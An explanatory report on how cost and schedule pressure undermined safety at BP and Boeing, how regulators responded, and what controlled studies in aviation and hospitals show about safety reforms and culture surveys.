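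BP agreed that the accident could have been prevented. But when the board presented its preliminary findings on budget cuts, a company spokesman said he did not understand the basis for some of its comments, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. A separate panel that BP had set up could not conclude whether the company had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects to save costs. This does not contradict the board's findings, because when headquarters demands the same percentage cut from every plant, a gauge can go unrepaired without anyone deciding that it should.

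The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted federal rules requiring companies to assess the safety effects of mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. These rules would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a cut.

### Why falling injury rates misled BP

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the panel, and its members included Bowman of Naval Reactors and Leveson. Its main finding was that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Process safety is the prevention of explosions, releases and other large technical failures, as opposed to falls, vehicle accidents and other injuries to individual workers.

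The usual American injury rate counts recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year, but not deaths. In July 2004, four months after the $30 million fire and two months after a contractor fell to his death, Texas City's managers could therefore report a "best ever" rate to a senior executive from London. Meanwhile, leaks and spills from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

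Protection against everyday injuries and protection against major accidents can move in opposite directions for years. Suppose that stricter rules on ladders and seat belts halve a refinery's injuries, while neglected pipes raise the chance of a major explosion from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 20. In 19 years out of 20 there will be no explosion, and the managers will see only the better injury rate.

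The confusion affected decisions at both BP and its regulator. BP's refining executives considered intervening at Texas City but held back because its injury rate had improved. The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it was less likely to notice a refinery with few injuries and badly corroded pipes. Because both relied on the same misleading measure, OSHA was poorly placed to catch BP's mistake.

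BP put real effort into safety. In 2004 staff at Texas City recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked, but the programme seldom covered equipment or management. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees that year heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. They also found that managers could put off spending on equipment because any consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". This delay leaves a gap in Hausman's argument that owners who pay for accidents have reason to prevent them. BP paid heavily for the explosion, but the managers who had saved the money in the 1990s had mostly moved on.

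The panel's comparison of the five refineries suggests that local managers have some room to resist cost pressure. Bowman (2007) told Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman* that the panel had found a very open and trusting atmosphere at BP's Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, but that managers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting had not established one. All five refineries still had serious weaknesses in process safety.

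### Deepwater Horizon and the divided regulator

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) records 11 deaths and 17 injuries. The work was about six weeks behind schedule. A pressure test that day had indicated that the well was not sealed, but the crew and BP's representatives on the rig explained the result away. Managers from both companies were visiting at the time, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

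The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP, Transocean and the offshore regulator had again concentrated on personal injuries. The Board (2016) also found that BP's individual performance plans lacked measures of process safety and that Transocean's bonuses gave process safety too little weight. Transocean called 2010 the best year for safety in its history, based on its statistics, and paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

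A near miss had also gone unheeded, as at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. In December 2009 a Transocean crew in the North Sea almost lost control of a well after misjudging whether it was sealed, but the lessons never reached the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon*. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports the board's view that lessons from earlier near misses at both companies could have helped them. BP's reforms after Texas City were limited in the same way, because they focused mainly on refineries, and drilling was a separate business with its own managers.

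The offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. An inspector who delayed a well could therefore delay revenue that colleagues in the same agency were supposed to bring in. Between 2010 and 2011 the Department of the Interior split these tasks among three agencies, listed in Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle*. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety, and a third office collected the revenue.

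There is little evidence of what the division achieved. Six years after the explosion, a draft report by the Chemical Safety Board found that a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf, according to ISHN's *Offshore risk management, regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* (2016). The board thought the new rules still put too little responsibility on companies to reduce risk and gave the regulator too little power. The absence of another blowout on that scale in American waters is weak evidence of success because such disasters are rare. If one happened every 40 years on average, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in 16 years. Interior also tightened its rules on well design and safety management at about the same time, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of separating the offices.

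In July 2026 Interior reversed the change. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order combining leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Interior says it will keep all existing protections. *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (Holland & Knight, 2026) quotes Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, who attributes the merger to a long discussion about efficiency and not to pressure from the oil industry. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026) reports that senior Democrats in Congress have asked GAO to investigate.

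Noe may be right about the motive, but the new agency's workload is a problem either way. It will manage a large expansion of oil leasing and the country's first offshore mining industry, while the proposed 2027 budget would cut its staff and funds, according to Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. The reform was also easy to undo because the U.S. Department of the Interior had divided the old agency by a secretary's order in 2010, and another secretary could reunite it the same way. By contrast, Congress wrote the structure of Naval Reactors into law.

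### The commercial choice behind the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing could respond by designing a new aircraft or by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. As Barkett and colleagues explain, modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and would spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Boeing promised one customer, Southwest Airlines, $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Any feature that made the new model, the 737 MAX, fly differently from the old one therefore became a commercial problem.

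The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so the nose tended to rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped one of the two conditions and let it move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time. One faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing judged each change acceptable because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, but it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

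In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a sensor failed. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

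### Company employees who certify for the regulator

American law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer. At the time of the crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them. The arrangement can reasonably be defended, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, the FAA could not easily hire 1,500 people like them, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under the system. But Boeing paid the people who judged its designs, much as AI labs employ the people who test their models. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

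Moving the work back to the FAA would not have solved the whole problem. Barkett and colleagues report that a congressional investigation found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. The FAA's recent surveys of its safety staff are somewhat encouraging. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), officials said the 2023 survey showed that employees felt free to speak up but that leaders needed to explain their decisions better. But only 37% of staff replied, compared with 70% or more in similar surveys at the NRC.

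In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who does the work it delegates, banned managers from interfering with that work, and ordered an expert panel to examine safety culture at Boeing and similar companies.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. The plug was a door-sized panel that filled an opening for an emergency exit the airline did not need. Nobody died, because the seat beside it was empty and the aircraft had not reached cruising altitude.

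The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that four bolts had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so that a supplier's staff could repair some rivets, and someone closed it again without the bolts. Nobody had recorded the opening, so no inspector knew to check it. The aircraft made about 150 flights as the plug gradually worked loose. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a problem with removal records that inspectors had repeatedly noted.

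The expert panel reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, most or all of them before the blowout. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Executives described the system they had put in place, but many employees did not understand it, partly because its procedures were complicated and kept changing. Some doubted that their reports would stay confidential. Boeing had moved the delegated engineers under separate management, but the panel thought company managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. The Baker Panel described a related problem at BP's refineries, "initiative overload", in which headquarters sent more well-meant programmes than staff could absorb.

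The FAA responded later in January 2024 by limiting production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. It also sent more inspectors to the factories and told Boeing to produce a plan to improve quality. Boeing and the FAA agreed to track six measures, including rework hours, parts shortages, and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft moves to the next position on the line. The last is particularly relevant to the door plug, because finishing jobs out of sequence makes it easier to lose track of what someone has opened or removed.

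### Boeing in late 2026

The FAA raised the limit in October 2025 after a review, and Boeing moved to 42 aircraft a month. The agency supported an increase to 47 in May 2026, after what AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* calls extensive reviews by FAA inspectors. Reports differ on whether a formal limit still applied by then. AviationPros says the FAA had lifted it in October, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as capped at 42.

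Boeing has found the new rate difficult to sustain. On 27 October 2026 its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that stabilising production at 47 a month was taking longer than expected and would continue into 2027. He postponed the increase to 52 until the second half of that year (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, 2026). Boeing will also miss its 2026 target of 500 deliveries in the 737 programme, partly because wing production is slow (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). A fourth assembly line, in Everett, cleared a regulatory hurdle in November but still has to pass an FAA audit before it can start deliveries (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

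Ortberg also said that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025. This is a more useful measure than an injury rate because it concerns the aircraft. But it is Boeing's own figure, and it may overstate the improvement because the factories were still recovering from a seven-week strike at the start of 2025. Rework also counts only the defects that somebody finds, so it would not have included the missing bolts of 2023.

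Evidence from employees is less favourable, though older. The Seattle Times reported that 67% of respondents to Boeing's 2025 staff survey said they were proud to work there, compared with 91% in 2013. Pride does not reliably show whether a mechanic would stop the line over a missing record, and the survey came before the latest production increases. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated approval authority to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own aircraft, a power it had taken away for the MAX in 2019.

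Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory who now runs the Foundation for Aviation Safety, is one of the company's most persistent critics. In June 2018, as the factory was moving to 52 aircraft a month, he urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He argues that Boeing and the authorities have never properly investigated whether manufacturing faults contributed to the two crashes. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to MCAS and the sensors that fed it, but the door plug blowout showed that his worries about the factory were justified.

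Ortberg's decision to delay the rate increase to 52 is better evidence of change than any of the company's figures, because Boeing's debts and its orders for more than 6,200 commercial aircraft give it reason to build faster. In 2018 managers kept raising the rate while unfinished work piled up. But Boeing cannot build aircraft without wings, so the delay does not prove that its managers would hold back if the parts were available.

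### What changed the companies' behaviour

Governments, boards and outside panels tried several ways of making BP and Boeing safer. They acted at very different speeds.

| Measure | Where someone used it | What changed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | BP removed completion of process-safety tasks from its bonus formula in 2003 | Texas City completed 79% of them in 2004, down from 95% in 2002 | Within two years |
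| Outside monitor | BP's American refineries, from 2007 | BP's board got independent reports on the refineries | About two years after the explosion |
| Production cap | Boeing, from January 2024 | Boeing could not plan to build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month | Within three weeks |
| Prosecution | BP pleaded guilty over Texas City; Boeing settled a fraud charge over the MAX | Fines and promises of better compliance | About two years |
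| New measures | Oil refining, from 2010; Boeing, from 2024 | Managers and regulators began to follow leaks, rework and unfinished jobs | Five years for refineries, a few months for Boeing |

The bonus figures suggest that pay can quickly change which work managers finish. They come from one refinery with no comparison site, but its process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. The danger is that managers will work on whatever the formula counts, as they did with injuries. In 2024 Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of the annual bonus formula in its commercial aircraft business. Nobody can separate the effect of this change from the effects of the cap, the inspectors and new senior managers, which all came within the same year.

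CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety* describes the Baker Panel's criticisms of BP. The company accepted all of the panel's recommendations. The Independent gives as its main example a monitor who would check BP's progress for five years. The *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the third of those years, but the monitor's task was to report on refineries, so he had no reason to examine a drilling rig.

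Prosecution did not prevent further accidents at BP or Boeing. BP was still on probation for the Texas City explosion when the *Deepwater Horizon* blew up. In October 2009 OSHA had proposed an $87 million fine, largely because it believed BP had not corrected hazards it agreed to fix in 2005. Boeing's settlement of January 2021 required three years of good conduct, and the door plug blew out two days before they ended. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the Justice Department settled again without a conviction and required Boeing to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. The prosecutions may have deterred other companies, but the records of BP and Boeing cannot show whether they did.

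New measures took longest where a whole industry had to agree on them. In April 2010, the month of the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting process-safety events at refineries, but the standard did not cover offshore drilling. Boeing and the FAA settled on their six measures within a few months because they had only one product to consider and Boeing could not increase output without the FAA's agreement.

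The production cap worked faster than the other measures and acted on the source of the pressure. A fine takes money from a company after an accident, whereas the cap meant that Boeing could sell more aircraft only by improving quality. Its direct effect is easy to overstate, because supply problems, Boeing's own slowdown and the strike kept output below the limit of 38 a month until the middle of 2025. A cap also needs a regulator that can count output and has the legal power to limit it. OSHA had no such power over how many barrels Texas City refined.

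## Measured tests of reforms and of pressure, 1976 to the present

Boeing's reforms came too close together to tell which helped. Researchers can learn more where many organisations do similar work and harm is common enough to count. Hospitals suit this research because they can record infections every month, and a hospital that hasn't yet changed anything can serve as a control for one that has. But hospital accidents mostly harm one patient at a time, so the findings may not apply to explosions and meltdowns.

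### Confidential reports and crew training in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

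The FAA promised leniency to pilots who reported their own mistakes, but many pilots distrusted an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA staff remove the names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received about two million reports.

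No controlled study shows how many accidents the system has prevented. Every American airline could use it from the start, so there is no comparison group, and the number of voluntary reports is an ambiguous measure. After the Dulles crash the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which probably prevented many similar crashes. Near-miss reporting is still hard to do well. The US Defense Department commissioned CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) to get advice on improving it.

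Airlines also began to train crews to challenge each other. In December 1978 a United airliner ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. The training that followed, known as crew resource management, teaches captains to invite objections and junior crew members to state them clearly. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of it in 2001. Crews generally liked the training, and in many studies they worked together better afterwards, though this was often observed in a simulator. The reviewers could not establish whether the training reduced accidents.

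Accidents are so rare that it is hard to test whether the training prevents them. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, counted about three accidents per million departures at large American airlines between 1980 and 1986. If the training halved that rate, researchers would need about 15 million flights with trained crews and another 15 million with untrained crews to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

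### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause an infection. In 2004 Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues started a programme in Michigan to prevent these infections. Staff had to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step.

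In a study of 103 intensive care units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. But the study had no control group, and the hospitals counted their own infections.

England tried to repeat the programme between 2009 and 2011 under the name *Matching Michigan*. More than 200 units joined in stages, so researchers could compare trained units with those still waiting. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from about 3.7 to 1.5. However, it was already falling before the training and did not fall any faster afterwards. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care also fell, although the programme did not target them. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* adds that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections.

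*Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study based on observation of the work, helps to explain this result. In 11 of the 17 participating units studied, the main or only response to the programme was to set up a system for collecting data. The recommended practices were already in wide use, even in two units outside the programme. The English study therefore tested what a national campaign added to practices that were already spreading. It found little added effect, but it did not show that the practices were useless.

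A randomised trial gives better evidence on that point. Jill Marsteller and colleagues reported in 2012 on 45 American intensive care units, some of which started the programme at once while the others waited. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group and from 2.71 to 2.16 in the second. The first group started with a higher rate, so some of its larger fall may have been a return to normal after a bad period. But the difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for starting rates.

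### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and its members introduce themselves by name.

In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a test of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. They compared 3,733 patients who had operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had them afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The researchers compared each hospital only with itself, so they could not separate the checklist's effect from other improvements, or from the extra care people take when someone is watching them.

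Ontario made the checklist compulsory in 2010. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted it. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was still large enough to rule out anything like the halving in the first trial, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

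Supporters of the checklist replied that three months was too short and that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without having the conversations. This is plausible. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but completed forms are much easier to count than honest answers. However, the same reply could explain away any disappointing result unless researchers measure how teams use the checklist before they look at the deaths.

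Later studies of the checklist were more favourable. In two Norwegian hospitals, researchers introduced it to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary programme reduced their death rate after surgery from 3.38% to 2.84%, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may be better managed anyway, so the Norwegian trial is the stronger evidence. A government that makes hospitals adopt a checklist quickly may not get the benefit that willing teams got from it.

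### Hospitals that copied high-reliability organisations

Some hospitals have tried to adopt the habits that the Berkeley group observed on aircraft carriers. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained its staff to prevent errors, investigated serious mistakes more thoroughly and held frequent briefings on current risks. Stephen Muething and colleagues reported in 2012 that its rate of serious safety events had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days.

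This is a large improvement, but at a single hospital with no comparison group. Hospital staff also decided which events were serious and preventable, and those judgements can shift during a campaign. A 2019 review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs found encouraging results from several programmes of this kind, but hardly any of them had a control group.

The Safer Patients Initiative in Britain also tried to change leadership and culture along with clinical practice, though it did not explicitly copy the Berkeley habits. For its second phase, Amirta Benning and colleagues compared nine participating hospitals with nine similar ones that did not take part. Care improved in many respects at the participating hospitals, but about as much at the others. Without this control group, the researchers would probably have credited the programme with changes that were happening across the health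 service.

### Airline finances and accidents

Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to financial trouble, so studies of pressure rely on naturally occurring differences. Rose used records from 1957 to 1986 for 35 American passenger airlines. She related each airline's accidents to its operating margin in the previous year, because the cost of an accident could lower profits in the year it happened. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

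In her data, an operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with an accident rate about 7.4% lower. At early-1980s rates, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is modest and just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

The estimated effect of profit margins on accidents is larger and more precise when each airline is compared only with its own long-run average. This counts against the idea that good managers produce both profits and safety. For the smaller airlines, the same rise in margin went with roughly 19% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines. She suggested that they could raise money more easily or that the FAA watched them more closely, but she had too little accident data to show that the effect depended on an airline's size.

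She also studied incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. Safer airlines may report more of what goes wrong, so this need not mean that profitable large airlines were more dangerous. Her model also estimated that international flights had only 1 to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, which is hard to believe unless crews failed to report most incidents on international flights.

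Later research partly supports her. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more data from after deregulation in 1978 and again found that lower profits went with worse safety, especially at small regional airlines. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that results were above or below the target.

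Madsen's explanation is that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it. This fits the months before the loss of *Columbia*, when NASA's managers were counting the days of slack before a deadline they still hoped to meet. It could also explain why earlier studies disagreed, since most had tested for a straight-line relationship. But he reconstructed the targets himself from each airline's recent results, and his 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a collision with a baggage cart.

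Financial weakness can make managers more careful about some risks. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of what airlines did after an accident destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their sales of aircraft by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%. A weak airline may not survive another crash, so its senior managers react to an obvious danger. The same airline may still cut training or maintenance, where the danger is harder to see. The study did not measure whether replacing the aircraft prevented accidents.

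Hausman's finding that nuclear safety improved under profit-seeking owners is compatible with these results. The buyers of the nuclear plants had a reason to earn more and the money to run the plants well, whereas the small airlines were short of money. The evidence suggests that financial strain is more dangerous than a profit motive.

### How people interpret near misses

Pressure does more damage if managers treat near misses as successes, and experiments suggest that they often do. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project that ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

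In a second set of experiments, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of disaster. A lower estimate would have made the riskier choice reasonable. A manager who feels safer in this way could quote the same failure rate as the engineers and still be more willing to go ahead.

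The effect of a near miss on later risk-taking depends on how people describe it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect what managers decide next.

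Participants in an experiment risk very little and usually decide alone, so these results cannot show how large the effect is in a working organisation. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the effect in airline records from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's summary of their paper, airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses whose danger was less apparent. These less obvious near misses are more worrying because they include events like the early O-ring erosion, which looked harmless to the people who had to decide whether to act.

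Leaders may be able to help staff recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of NASA's uncrewed missions, in which staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed more important. The study is a useful check on the experiments because it covers real missions over about two decades, but it does not show that later missions failed less often.

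### Whether organisations learn from failure

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai used each organisation's earlier successes and failures to predict whether its next rocket launch would fail. They studied more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations appeared to learn more from failures than from successes, and to forget the lessons from failures more slowly.

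Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a serious problem with this method. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of experience. When they analysed the attempts in the standard way, with running totals of successes and failures, they still found statistically significant "learning from failure".

A die can illustrate the error. Suppose someone counts every six as a failure and rolls sixes on the fourth and eighth rolls. Each stretch of four rolls ends with a failure, when the total of past successes is at its highest, so within each stretch more past successes seem to make failure more likely. But the overall failure rate isn't rising, so the calculation has to offset this false effect with another, in which each past failure seems to make the next one less likely.

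Running totals also make the usual significance test unreliable. When there is no effect, the test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time, but in the simulations it did so nearly half the time. Bennett and Snyder then applied a simpler method to liver transplant records, looking only at the few operations after each success or failure. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and by some measures a failure made another failure more likely.

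The critics did not reanalyse the rocket launches, so they have not shown that Madsen and Desai were wrong. Launch organisations might also learn more from failure than surgeons do, because a lost rocket usually leads to a long investigation and a patient's death may not. But the launch study is now weak evidence that organisations learn more from failures than from successes. The journal that published the criticism gave it an award in 2026. The judges, quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, said the flaw had shaped the conclusions of "an entire literature".

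### What safety culture surveys measure

Many organisations try to measure safety culture by asking staff how far they agree with statements such as "my manager would support me if I stopped unsafe work", then comparing the scores with accident records. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies of workplace safety. Groups with better scores had fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was about −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one, which accounts for about 15% of the differences in accidents between groups.

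Survey scores may be a result of accidents as much as a cause. Workers who have just seen a colleague injured have good reason to think less of their managers. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues compared studies of injuries before the survey with studies of injuries after it. Past injuries predicted survey scores better than the scores predicted later injuries.

Reverse causation alone can produce a correlation of the size that Christian and colleagues found. Suppose many factories are equally safe, each with a 20% chance of an accident in a given year. Their survey scores vary at random, but an accident lowers a factory's average score by one standard deviation. A researcher who surveys them all at the end of the year will find a correlation of about −0.37 between scores and accidents, even though culture caused none of the accidents.

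Researchers can reduce this problem by running the survey first and counting accidents afterwards, but they can't eliminate it. A factory with an old and dangerous machine may have accidents both before and after the survey, and a poor score in between. Ideally, researchers would also account for earlier accidents and for how hazardous the work is. They should leave out survey questions about past accidents, because otherwise part of the score is itself an accident count.

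In one of the broadest studies of a high-stakes industry, published in 2014, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes surveyed nearly 2,900 workers about safety culture at 63 American nuclear power sites, almost the whole industry. They compared the answers with the sites' safety performance in the same year and the next. Better scores generally went with better performance, but the relationships were modest and varied between measures. With only 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 can't be distinguished from chance, and researchers who test many pairs of measures will find a few stronger correlations by luck. None of the sites had a meltdown, so the study can't show whether the scores are related to the risk of one.

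A near disaster in Norway suggests that a safety culture survey can miss unsafe practices. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well under the oil platform Snorre A, which had 216 people on board, and rose through the sea around it, where a spark could have ignited the gas. Most people left by helicopter while a small crew brought the well under control, and nobody died. Stian Antonsen later compared a survey done on the platform before the blowout with the investigations that followed. In the survey, the safety culture had appeared generally good and people seemed to respect procedures, but investigators found that staff had repeatedly departed from procedures and failed to assess risks.

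The investigators may have been too harsh, since people who examine a near disaster expect to find faults. But staff may have answered the survey honestly and still been wrong about their own work. The National Academies use the psychologist Edgar Schein's distinction between an organisation's visible signs, its stated values and the shared assumptions its members take for granted. Questionnaires are best at recording stated values. If people on a platform no longer notice that they skip a step, they will honestly report that they follow the rules.

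Low response rates create another bias, because employees who fear retaliation may not answer. Only 30% of the FAA's safety staff answered its first annual survey in 2022, and some of them found the general questions about workplace culture irrelevant to their jobs. The agency switched to questions about safety the following year. The National Academies approved of the change but warned against relying heavily on scores, which they called "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". They think surveys are mainly useful for starting conversations between managers and staff. The evidence gives little support for using surveys as forecasts or targets.

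### The reforms ranked by evidence

The table ranks reforms by the strength of the evidence that they reduced harm, not by how much harm they may have prevented. A reform that averts one catastrophe in 50 years could be worth more than all the others and still rank near the bottom, because nobody could measure its effect.

| Reform | Best available evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
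| Better practices for inserting catheters | Infections fell by about 70% in a randomised trial, compared with 20% in units still waiting to start | Strong for the practices, weak for national campaigns to promote them |
| Surgical checklist | Fewer complications in a randomised Norwegian trial, but no significant change when Ontario made it compulsory | Moderate where teams use it willingly, weak for a mandate alone |
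| Crew resource management | Better teamwork in many of 58 evaluations | Moderate for behaviour, unknown for accidents |
| Submarine safety certification (SUBSAFE) | The US Navy has lost no certified submarine, but technology also improved | Suggestive, with no comparison group |
| Peer inspection of nuclear plants (INPO) | Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply, but every utility took part and regulation changed too | Suggestive, with no comparison group |
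| Hospital programmes based on high-reliability organisations | Fewer serious events at individual hospitals, but a controlled study of a similar programme found little extra benefit | Weak |
| Confidential reporting in aviation | About two million reports, with no measure of the accidents they prevented | Weak for accidents, though reports do reveal hazards |
| Safety culture surveys | Poor scores go with more accidents, partly because accidents lower the scores | Weak as a forecast, and no good evidence that surveys alone reduce accidents |

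## AI labs grow from research groups into high-stakes programmes, 2015 to mid-2026

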